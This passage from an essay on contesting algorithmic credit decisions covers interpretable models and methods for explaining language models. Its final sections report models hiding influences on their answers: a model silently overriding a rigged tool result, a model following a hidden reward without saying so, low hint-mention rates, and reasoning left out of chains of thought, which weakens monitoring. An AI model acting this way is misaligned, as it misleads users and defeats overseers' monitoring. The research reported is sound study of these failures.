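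The positive result for trees can be similarly weak. In the proof, the restriction takes effect once there are more people than different outputs the tree can give. A tree of depth three can give eight outputs, but a tree of depth thirty can give over a billion. Günther and colleagues call informativeness a minimum requirement and leave measuring how much information an explanation contains to future work.

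The negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, so applicants could not get around them by pooling their letters (for anchors, provided the rules do not overlap). The standard is very demanding because it counts only what a person can rule out with certainty. If the model could be anything at all, a person could infer nothing by that standard about the lender's next decision, even from its decisions on a thousand other applicants. People do learn from such records, because real models are rarely that erratic. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that an approach based on high probability might give different results.

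### Adding information about stability

Günther and colleagues do not conclude that explanations are useless. If an explanation indicates that a text classifier relies on the word "Posting", a developer can test this and loses only a little time if it is wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* likewise treats explanations as one signal to use alongside debugging and validation. The refused applicant cannot run such tests, so she needs the explanation itself to be reliable.

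A provider, such as a lender, could make an explanation more reliable by adding facts about the model, such as how far from the applicant the explanation stays roughly the same. The lender would report a radius r and a number δ. Between any two points within distance r of the applicant, the explanation changes by at most δ times the distance between them. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient accompanied by these two numbers is informative even if the recipient knows only that the model is smooth and its steepness is limited. However, many explanations might not be stable enough to qualify, since *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) lists sensitivity to small changes in the input among the main weaknesses of post-hoc methods.

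Somebody would have to establish r and δ for every point within the radius, which a program that only samples a black box cannot do. The guarantee also doesn't suit tree-based models, whose scores change in jumps. A proof that a counterfactual is the closest one would be more useful for those models, because it would mean that everyone more similar to the applicant than the counterfactual is gets the same decision she did. In either case, she would have to trust the lender's proof or have someone check it.

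### What it takes to overturn a decision

Knowing more about the model would not necessarily get the applicant her loan. Freiesleben and colleagues compare the lender's actual decision with two others. One is the decision that would match what she will in fact do, repay or default. The other is the decision that her true circumstances warrant, given the true probability that people like her repay and the risk the lender has chosen to accept. From these they derive four levels of contestability, listed here from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest:

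| Level | What is wrong | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would have repaid | Nobody can know yet |
| Epistemic contestability | The lender refused someone whose true circumstances warrant approval | Yes, as her correct score is 60 |
| "Somewhere" contestability | The model leads to a wrong decision for some similar set of inputs | No, if the formula is sound |
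| "Somewhere" inaccuracy | The model misjudges the probability for some similar set of inputs | No, if the formula is sound |

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that standard explanations reach only the two lowest levels, even when a person combines them with correct intuitions about lending. They trained a deep decision tree on German credit records. It refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also showed the larger amount counting in the applicant's favour. This inconsistency proves only that the model goes wrong somewhere nearby. An applicant could not use it to show that the refusal was wrong, because the refusal at 1,344 could be right and the approval at 1,382 wrong. The researchers chose the most striking case among all the refused applicants, and a tree that they describe as overfitting, so the example shows that this can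 happen but not how often.

Suppose, in a case adapted from one of theirs, that a lender approves people with more than a 50% chance of repaying. One applicant's true chance is 20%, but the model puts it at 40%. A very similar person's true chance is 26%, but the model puts it at 52%. The first applicant can show that the lender approves someone almost identical, but the lender was right to refuse her and should have refused the other person too. Anchors have the same limitation. A rule may conflict with what everyone considers a good reason for approval, but the conflict could come from other people the rule covers.

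The woman in the loan example could not even point to a conflict, because a late payment lowers her score, as anyone would expect.

### Evidence about the decision itself

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that bear on the person's own case. One is disagreement between equally good models. Training a model involves many arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about one person. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 30 would approve her. If approval is right, 70 of the models are wrong about her, and if refusal is right, 30 are. Either way, a model picked at random from this group has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. In general,

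probability of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share of models approving, share refusing)

A 30% chance of error is a good reason to look at the case again, but a lender could fairly reply that most of its models support the refusal. The models have to be chosen at random, without regard to the applicant, or the lender could pick ones that match its decision. The result also assumes that her recorded inputs are correct. In the loan example, all 100 models would receive the same false record of a late payment, so they might all produce a refusal and make a wrong decision look well supported.

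Another kind is overruling evidence, meaning facts the model does not consider that would change the decision. If the late payment really were hers, she might show that her bank had failed to make a transfer on time, or that her savings exceeded the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that an ideal predictor makes no more mistakes on average with extra facts than without them. If all mistakes count equally, this is guaranteed only when the lender approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay. With a stricter cut-off, more information can lead the lender to refuse more people who would have repaid, although it still does no worse by its own weighing of bad loans against lost customers. In practice, the lender has no model that includes her savings or the failed transfer, so she has to persuade a person that they matter. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to end in negotiation.

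She needs to show that the lender used incorrect input values. If she can prove that L should be 0, and the model approves her with L = 0, the lender cannot uphold the refusal without doubting its own model. This doesn't require a full explanation, but she has to see the inputs the lender used and find out what the model would have decided with the right ones. Freiesleben and colleagues call the latter "what-if" access and suggest limiting it to a small number of relevant queries. It resembles the direct testing that Bordt and colleagues recommend for examiners, and it leaves the lender less room to choose a convenient answer because the applicant decides what to ask.

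Lenders may object that such queries expose trade secrets, and Freiesleben and colleagues accept that this could happen. Their account also assumes that the lender wants to follow its own standards, and they leave open who should supply the evidence or mediate if the lender does not. In the example, two queries, one with the late payment and one without, would be enough to show that the entry decided the outcome. But she would still need the records of whoever reported the payment to prove that it was someone else's.

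## Models simple enough to read directly

A lender can avoid post-hoc explanations by using an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. The calculation then serves as the explanation, so the explanation cannot differ from what the model computed. Such models are much older than the methods for explaining black boxes. People used to write them by hand, and computers can now fit them to data.

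### Scorecards

A scorecard gives points for facts about a person and adds them up. The loan model fits on one, with an extra row for the interaction, the penalty that depends on two inputs at once:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Everyone starts with | 70 |
| Income above the threshold | +10 |
| Three or more open debts | −10 |
| Recorded late payment | −15 |
| Both three or more debts and a late payment | a further −10 |
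| Needed for approval | 60 |

The refused applicant can check her score of 35 by hand. She can also take out the late payment, which removes the last penalty too, and see that she would have scored 60. Freiesleben and colleagues wanted lenders to answer "what-if" queries of this kind, but an applicant who has the scorecard can answer them herself.

Only the interaction row takes some thought, and the lender probably doesn't need it. Deleting it raises the score of people with both the debts and the late payment to 45 or 55, but the lender still refuses them, so all eight kinds of applicant get the same decision as before. The row would matter only if the lender also used the score for something else, such as setting interest rates.

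Good scorecards are hard to make by hand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, mentions a collaborator who spent months adding, removing and rounding variables. A program called RiskSLIM helped him. It chooses whole-number points b between −10 and 10 that minimise

(1/n) × Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ × Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ × (number of non-zero points)

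Here n is the number of past cases, and xᵢⱼ is fact j about case i. The outcome yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and −1 if it did not. The first part grows when the points lead to confident wrong predictions. The second adds a penalty of λ for every fact used, which keeps the scorecard short. One scorecard made this way uses five items about age and past arrests to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, a total of 1 means 50%, and the maximum of 4 means 95.3%.

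### Decision trees

A decision tree reaches its result through a series of questions. For the loan, the first question would be whether the file shows a late payment. If not, the lender approves. If so, it refuses anyone with three or more debts and approves the rest only if their income is above the threshold. The tree reproduces all eight decisions, but it gives no scores, so a refused applicant cannot tell how close she came to approval.

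A tree has to be sparse, meaning that it has few questions, or nobody will be able to follow it. Older programs add one question at a time, and Rudin warns that they might use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. Newer ones look for the tree that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × size of the tree

The size can be the number of leaves, the points at which the tree gives a result. The loan tree has four leaves and makes no errors. A tree that checks only for a late payment has two leaves, but it wrongly refuses one of the eight kinds of applicant, those with a late payment, a high income and few debts. If all eight kinds are equally common and λ is 0.01, the larger tree has the better (lower) score, 0.04 against 0.145. If λ is 0.1, the smaller tree does, with 0.325 against 0.4. The person who sets λ therefore decides how many more mistakes to accept in exchange for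 a simpler rule.

The loan tree could also test income before debts. It would be just as small and make the same eight decisions, but it would refuse the applicant based on her late payment and income rather than her late payment and debts. Anchors had the same ambiguity, but here the lender uses only one of the two trees, so only one account of the refusal describes the actual calculation.

### Generalised additive models

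Many risks don't rise or fall in a straight line. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives the example of reoffending, where the risk should fall with age and then level off. A generalised additive model can represent this because it has a curve for each input instead of a fixed number of points:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the probability of the event, such as default, β₀ is a starting value, and fⱼ is the curve for input j. To read a prediction, a person reads the height of each curve at the applicant's value for that input, adds the heights to β₀ and converts the total into a probability. Some versions also include terms for pairs of inputs. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes how heatmaps display these terms, with a colour for each combination of values.

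Suppose a lender's model starts at −2.0. An applicant's income adds 0.4, her debts add 0.5, a recent late payment adds 0.8, and the combination of debts and late payment adds another 0.3. The total is 0, which means a 50% chance of default. Without the late payment, the total would be −1.1, which means a chance of about 25%. She can calculate this with printed curves and a calculator, although most people would find it tedious with thirty curves.

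### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that organisations should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions when they could use interpretable models. Her argument has four main premises:

1. A post-hoc explanation cannot match a black box everywhere. If it did, it could replace the black box.
2. Unreliable explanations and overcomplicated models can do serious harm in high-stakes decisions.
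3. For data made up of meaningful facts, there is usually an interpretable model about as accurate as the best black box.
4. Finding that model takes extra work, but the work costs less than a flawed or overcomplicated model would.

The claim about unfaithfulness is strongest against explanations that replace the black box with a simpler stand-in, as LIME does. If a stand-in agrees with the model 90% of the time, a person cannot tell whether her case is in the other 10%. Even a stand-in that always agrees may use different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, which predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. But her claim about unfaithfulness is too strong for counterfactual explanations.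 "You would have been approved without the late payment" can be exactly true of a black box, though incomplete, which is a less serious fault than being unfaithful.

Rudin's example of harm is close to the loan applicant's problem. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. With five factors, the figure would be about 5%, and a defendant could check them in a minute. COMPAS also doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, which judges are supposed to weigh separately. Rudin suspects many judges don't know COMPAS leaves it out.

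The existence of accurate simple models is the premise that needs most support. Rudin relies on what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains all the models whose error is within some margin ε of the best:

R(ε) = all models f with error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε

If the set of models that perform about equally well is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves this under certain assumptions, and *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why the set might be large. Two borrowers with identical files may behave differently because one loses her job. A complicated model partly learns such accidents and then does worse on new borrowers. Analysts respond by restricting themselves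 to simpler models, and a larger share of those perform about equally well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that this reasoning doesn't apply when a complicated rule determines outcomes without any randomness. Loan repayment is partly random, so a good simple model is likely to exist, but a lender still has to look for it.

Rudin also cites a model, produced by a program called CORELS, that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. Its error rates on data from Broward County, Florida, were similar to those of COMPAS. Another of her examples is a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Interpretable models did as well as the black boxes, and an additive model won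 one of the prizes.

She proposes a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker proposal seems easier to defend, because nobody has to settle in advance whether an interpretable model can match the black box's accuracy.

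### Measured differences in accuracy

Recent benchmarks mostly support Rudin on credit data, but less so on tables of data in general. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 types of model on 51 datasets. The additive model was an Explainable Boosting Machine, which builds its curves from many small trees. For yes-or-no outcomes, the measure is AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it.

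| Task | Measure | Linear model | Additive model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which borrowers will get into financial difficulty | AUC (higher is better) | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Which bank customers will accept an offer | AUC (higher is better) | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.766 |
| How much sound a wing section makes | Error (lower is better) | 4.743 | 1.935 | 1.074 |

For borrowers, the best model correctly ranked only about two more pairs in every thousand than the additive model. The linear model did clearly worse, so a lender that used the simplest option would lose some accuracy. On the wing measurements, the additive model's error was 80% higher than the best model's. This fits Rudin's distinction, since physics largely determines the outcome there, with little randomness. It also fits a warning in *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) that additive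 models do badly when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many inputs. The benchmark averages several trained versions of most models, including the additive one, so a lender that wanted a single set of curves might get slightly worse results than those reported here.

A health study found a similarly small difference. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an Explainable Boosting Machine had an AUC of 0.8430, against 0.8440 for TabICL, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from tables. The Explainable Boosting Machine scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL needed about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

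Networks of this kind have improved quickly, and the broader comparison now looks worse for interpretable models. *TabAbax* (2026) reports the TabArena rankings as of October 2026, which use Elo ratings based on how often one method beats another. The additive model had a rating of 1,254, compared with 1,359 for XGBoost, a popular tree-based black box, and 1,957 for the leader, Kumo-Tabular. These ratings imply that XGBoost would beat the additive model on about 65% of datasets and Kumo-Tabular would do so on about 98%.

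Elo doesn't measure the size of a win, but the rankings also give each method's average gap to the best result on each dataset. The gap was 20.6% for the additive model, 17.8% for XGBoost and 4.4% for Kumo-Tabular. It is relative, so it can look large where every model is nearly perfect. Still, "no trade-off" is too strong as a general claim about tabular data in 2026. Replacing XGBoost with an additive model reduces performance only slightly on average, but replacing the newest networks with one can reduce it more. The 2025 credit results don't include those networks, so a lender would have to measure the difference on its own records.

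Choosing an interpretable model would also require trying several. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions. Methods that search for especially short models took much longer to train.

Another option is to make the new networks partly readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) changes TabICL's last step so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. The modified model's accuracy on 55 datasets was 82.88%, within 0.2% of the original's. An applicant could see which past borrowers counted most in her refusal, but a neural network would still have computed how similar they were to her.

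### Objections

Scorecards and trees don't work on raw images or text, where a single pixel or letter means little. Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate these fields. For images, she points to networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow, and add up the similarities. These networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from, though their measure of similarity is learned. Other designs use concepts that people labelled by hand. No comparably simple model exists for free-form reasoning in text, so a lender that uses a language model to assess applicants' letters cannot switch to a scorecard without first turning the letters into a few defined facts.

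A readable model can also contain bad rules or receive false data. In 1928, the criminologist Ernest Burgess published a parole scorecard that anyone could read, but it unfairly counted being a "recent immigrant" against a prisoner. The CORELS model explicitly treats young men differently from young women. Rudin argues that people can more easily find and debate unfairness they can see, which is true, but someone still has to do so. Similarly, the scorecard shows the loan applicant exactly how much the false late payment affected her score, but she still has to get the error removed.

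Simplicity can even make a model unfair. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that additive models using very few inputs can miss patterns that matter for small groups, and that equally accurate additive models can contradict each other. Rudin sees an advantage in having many good models, because experts can pick the one that makes most sense. That freedom is less welcome in a dispute, because a lender could pick the model whose curves look most respectable. But the lender would then have to make its decisions with that model, a constraint that a post-hoc explanation doesn't impose.

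Companies that charge for each prediction have a commercial reason to avoid simple models, because customers could copy a short scorecard and stop paying. Rudin regards this as a major obstacle that only policy can remove, and suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing the model. Alternatively, a lender that refuses anyone who meets at least one rule on a long list could keep most of its model private by showing each rejected applicant only the rule that applied to her. That explanation is exact, but she would not learn whether another rule would stop her next time.

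Rudin responds to the concern about gaming by arguing that a well-designed score rewards real improvement. Someone who pays off debts to gain points becomes a safer borrower. This argument fails for inputs that predict default without affecting it. If a lender penalised night-time applications, people who knew this would apply in the morning and be no more likely to repay.

### What lenders and public bodies use

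According to Górski, financial institutions often choose simple credit-scoring algorithms because their staff find them easier to work with, but even logistic regression, a standard linear method, takes some expertise to read. The industry has long used scorecards. In 2001, Bruce Hoadley of Fair Isaac (now FICO) reported that one of his scorecards had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connections. Breiman thought this was an exception. Complex models such as XGBoost are also common in finance, according to the Bank of England's survey, though it covered far more than credit decisions.

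The evidence on public bodies is less complete. Physicians have developed hundreds of scoring systems, and hospitals use them widely. American courts have relied on COMPAS, which experts designed from surveys rather than by machine learning. Rudin concludes from its documentation that COMPAS would be an interpretable model if its owner published it. If that is right, a defendant who cannot follow a COMPAS score would be prevented by trade secrecy rather than by the model's complexity.

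## Explaining large neural networks and language models

Methods that query a black box also work on a large language model (LLM), such as one that a lender uses to read applicants' letters and credit files. But they become slow and awkward when the input is several pages of prose instead of three yes-or-no facts. Researchers have developed other ways to explain such models. Some examine the numbers inside the network while it processes a text. Others rely on what the model writes, either its reasoning before it answers or the reasons it gives when asked afterwards.

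Suppose the refused applicant's lender uses a language model. The lender gives the model her letter, her file and the lending rules, and the model writes "refuse" and a paragraph of reasons. Her file still contains the stranger's late payment. She needs to know whether that entry led to the refusal, but she may not be able to tell from the reasons the model wrote.

### Features inside the network

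A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates which token is likely to come next. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for it, called an activation. In a model with 36 layers, a 1,000-token application produces 36,000 activations, each containing thousands of numbers. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can print every activation.

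A single number in those lists means little, because the unit that produces it, called a neuron, typically responds to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, which means that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so not every concept can have its own neuron.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo the mixing. It approximates an activation h as a sum of features from a long list:

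ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Here dᵢ is a fixed list of numbers that represents feature i, and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, which for most features is zero. In a common version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

The first part is the error in reproducing the activation. The second is a penalty for using features, weighted by λ. For example, an activation might be two numbers, (2, 2), and the list might contain three features of equal length, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.707, 0.707). The first two features together reproduce the activation with a strength of 2 each, giving a penalty of 4λ. The third reproduces it alone with a strength of 2.83, giving a penalty of 2.83λ, so training tends to use the third feature instead. The list can therefore hold more features than an activation has numbers, as long as only a few are active at a time.

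Šekrst and Geld point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that nothing in this formula rewards features that people can understand. A person or another language model has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to, by reading the passages where it is most active and labelling what they have in common, for example "late payments". A program can test the label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. But a label can pass this test and still be wrong. If most of the test passages about late payments came from debt collectors' letters, a feature that responds to the tone of such letters could be labelled "late payments" without anyone noticing.

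### Tracing an answer through the network

Features show what a network represents at one point. An attribution graph shows how features affect each other on the way to an answer, much as a feature attribution shows how inputs affect a score. Sparse autoencoders are a poor basis for such graphs because each of their features usually combines a great many neurons, and tracing a feature's effects means following them all. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda instead use a transcoder, which imitates a calculation rather than an activation by predicting a block of neurons' output from its input, using only a few features.

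Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained transcoders whose features can affect all later layers. Their loss function has the same two parts:

Σ over layers ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ × Σ over features tanh(c × wᵢ × aᵢ)

Here y is the real output of a layer's neurons, and ŷ is the transcoder's imitation. aᵢ is the strength of feature i, wᵢ is the size of its connections to the outputs, and λ and c are settings. The function tanh rises steeply and then levels off at 1, so a very strong feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a fairly strong one, and the penalty works roughly as a count of active features.

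The transcoder can then take the place of the original neurons. In a small 18-layer model, this stand-in gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, after the researchers had left out the easy ones. To study one prompt, they add an error term wherever the stand-in departs from the original. The outputs then match exactly, but nobody can interpret the error terms. The graph connects the active features, with

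effect of feature s on feature t = strength of s × weight of the connection from s to t

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections between features. A program removes the least influential features, typically leaving about a tenth of them. Those that remain explain 20% less of the model's behaviour than the full set. There are still hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group related features by hand into a readable diagram.

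Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly gave Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly.

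The graph was only a hypothesis, since it described the stand-in. To test it, the researchers changed the original model's activations. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They had fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the explanation to fit the results. Šekrst and Geld accept this as the best available standard, because a wrong explanation could have failed the test. They add that the features still belong to the stand-in, so the test does not remove all doubt.

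Deleting the late payment from the refused applicant's file and running the model again would be a much simpler way to find out whether it mattered. Changing activations is more useful for concepts that the input does not mention, such as Texas in this example. A lender's model might infer from an applicant's prose that she is foreign, and the file would have no entry to delete.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs also don't explain how the model allocates attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. A graph might show that the late payment influenced a refusal without showing why the model attended more to that entry than to the applicant's savings.

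### Turning activations into sentences

Because each graph takes so much expert work, researchers have looked for a way to get readable text from an activation in one step. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to explain. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a few short fragments of text about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only that text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

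‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the text and R(z) is the reconstruction. The usual measure of success is

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average error of the reconstructions ÷ average error of always guessing the mean activation)

A value of 0 means the text is no help, and 1 means perfect recovery. The researchers started the verbaliser off with summaries written by another Claude model, which gave values of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised these to between 0.6 and 0.8. The formula does not require readable text, and early runs without the summaries sometimes turned into gibberish that the reconstructor could still use.

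In one safety test of Claude Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. The researchers had secretly rigged the code tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the tool's result, so the user would naturally have assumed that the figure came from the tool.

The researchers ran the verbaliser along the transcript. Its text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before the tool ran and then returned to that figure afterwards. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to mislead. They then drew an attribution graph. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both influenced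 the answer, but the earlier calculation had the stronger effect.

This behaviour would matter to a lender, whose model could receive a figure from a credit bureau, use its own estimate instead and write a letter implying that it used the bureau's figure. In the test, the model happened to be right and the tool wrong, but a user could not tell from the answer which of them had produced it.

### Whether the sentences are true

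The verbaliser makes false claims at a substantial rate, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that more training did not reduce it. Given a passage about Korean history, for instance, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. This is a serious weakness for explaining individual decisions, because the refused applicant's whole case depends on a detail.

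Anyone can check a claim about the passage by reading it, but claims about what the model was doing with the passage are harder to verify. Šekrst and Geld argue that accurately reconstructing an activation from a text does not verify such claims. The text may contain enough information to recover the activation while misdescribing what the activation does, just as "the red-haired accountant on the third floor" may lead a visitor to the right person even if she is a lawyer. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator might treat such a text as testimony, or take the absence of any mention of a problem as proof that there was none.

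Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer some evidence that the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words and not in a hidden code. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French barely affected the reconstruction. Removing true claims also worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones, though the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

Better evidence comes from changing the text and checking whether the model's behaviour changes too. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the verbaliser's text described a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the text to be about a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house", though some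 lines were garbled. The plan described in the text therefore had some effect on the poem, even if the description was incomplete.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied information that a model has but does not report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, to infer facts such as a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with the verbaliser's text about a few of its own activations than with the original document. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.8, was much more accurate from the document alone.

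This could help auditors. A model that assesses loan applications could infer an applicant's age or native language from her letter without mentioning either, and a verbaliser might reveal this. The auditor would still have to show that the information affected decisions, for example by rewriting letters to remove the clues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly used a verbaliser to find out why a version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The verbaliser's text kept describing the user as a Russian speaker, which led them to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

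The results are less encouraging for the applicant's question of what the model would have done with a different file. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether the verbaliser's text revealed that a misleading hint had changed Qwen3-8B's answer. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped much. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several methods of reading activations, including this one, were no better than the plain transcript for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

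The published percentages for these methods measure different things, and nobody should read any of them as the share of a model's behaviour that researchers understand:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 50% | Test prompts on which the transcoder-based stand-in for an 18-layer model gives the same next token |
| About 80% | Behaviour explained by an attribution graph that remains after a program simplifies it |
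| About 25% | Prompts for which Lindsey and colleagues found the graph satisfying |
| 60–80% | Variation between activations that the reconstructor recovers from text |

### Reasoning that the model writes out

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is much easier to read than activations and needs no labelling. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called it a unique opportunity to check what AI systems intend to do, but warned that it was imperfect and might not last. A model can also give reasons after its answer, but it may produce this post-hoc explanation without access to the process that led to the answer.

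A written chain of thought is more plausibly part of the process that produces the answer, since each token the model writes becomes input for the next. If a model can't solve a problem without writing, the text must contain some of the work. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes the steps a model took from why it gave a certain answer. For example, a lender's model might write out the sum of an applicant's debts but omit that her postcode changed the decision. The applicant mostly wants to know why the model decided as it did.

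### Tests with hints

Researchers test the faithfulness of such explanations by planting an influence whose effect they can measure. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a mark beside one of the options. If the answer changes to the marked option, they check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint. The result is

mention rate = changed answers whose explanation mentions the hint ÷ all answers that the hint changed

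Suppose the hint changes 80 of 200 answers, and the explanations for 20 of those 80 mention it. The mention rate is 25%. The other 120 answers do not count because the hint made no difference to them, so their explanations need not mention it. Models choose tokens partly at random, so a careful experimenter repeats each question to rule out changes that would have happened without the hint.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often reasoning models mention a hint that changed their answer (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones, but the experiment shows that a fluent chain of thought can omit something that changed the answer, and can do so more often than not.

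Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a more extreme case with Claude Opus 4.6. They asked the model for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Without further instructions, it always gave an odd number. When the instructions included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number. The model never mentioned the reward, but the verbaliser's text did. When the researchers edited that text to describe a penalty instead, and altered the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

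The setting is artificial, and the behaviour depended on the size of the reward and small details of the prompt. The researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld also question whether the altered activations represented a belief about the reward or just the content of the instruction. For someone contesting a decision, that question matters less than the fact that the line of code changed the answer and the model's explanation omitted it.

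Newer tests use influences that look more like the contents of a credit file. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) covers 12 models, and its influences include stored facts about a user that may affect the advice she gets and suggestions that push a model towards the wrong moral judgement. A separate program reads only the chain of thought and tries to predict the effect on the answer. This test is easier to pass than one that requires an explicit mention, because the reasoning can reveal an influence indirectly. It also requires a competent reader, and an applicant with no experience of such texts may not be one.

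Hint tests measure how a model behaves across many cases, so even a high mention rate would not show that the refused applicant's own explanation is accurate. The tests also cover only the influences that testers thought to plant, so they would miss one that the lender would not think of, such as a stranger's late payment.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

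One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026). The models that AISI had tested before could only solve problems that would take the student up to about six minutes.

A trained person needs far less than 40 minutes of hard thought to decide on an ordinary loan application. Lending differs from mathematics, but a model like this could probably reach the decision before writing a word. Its chain of thought might still be accurate, but a reader couldn't assume so on the grounds that the model needed it to reach the decision.

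Models are also gaining control over what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little such control. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI only tested models with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring their reasoning useful, especially for behaviour that requires long reasoning.

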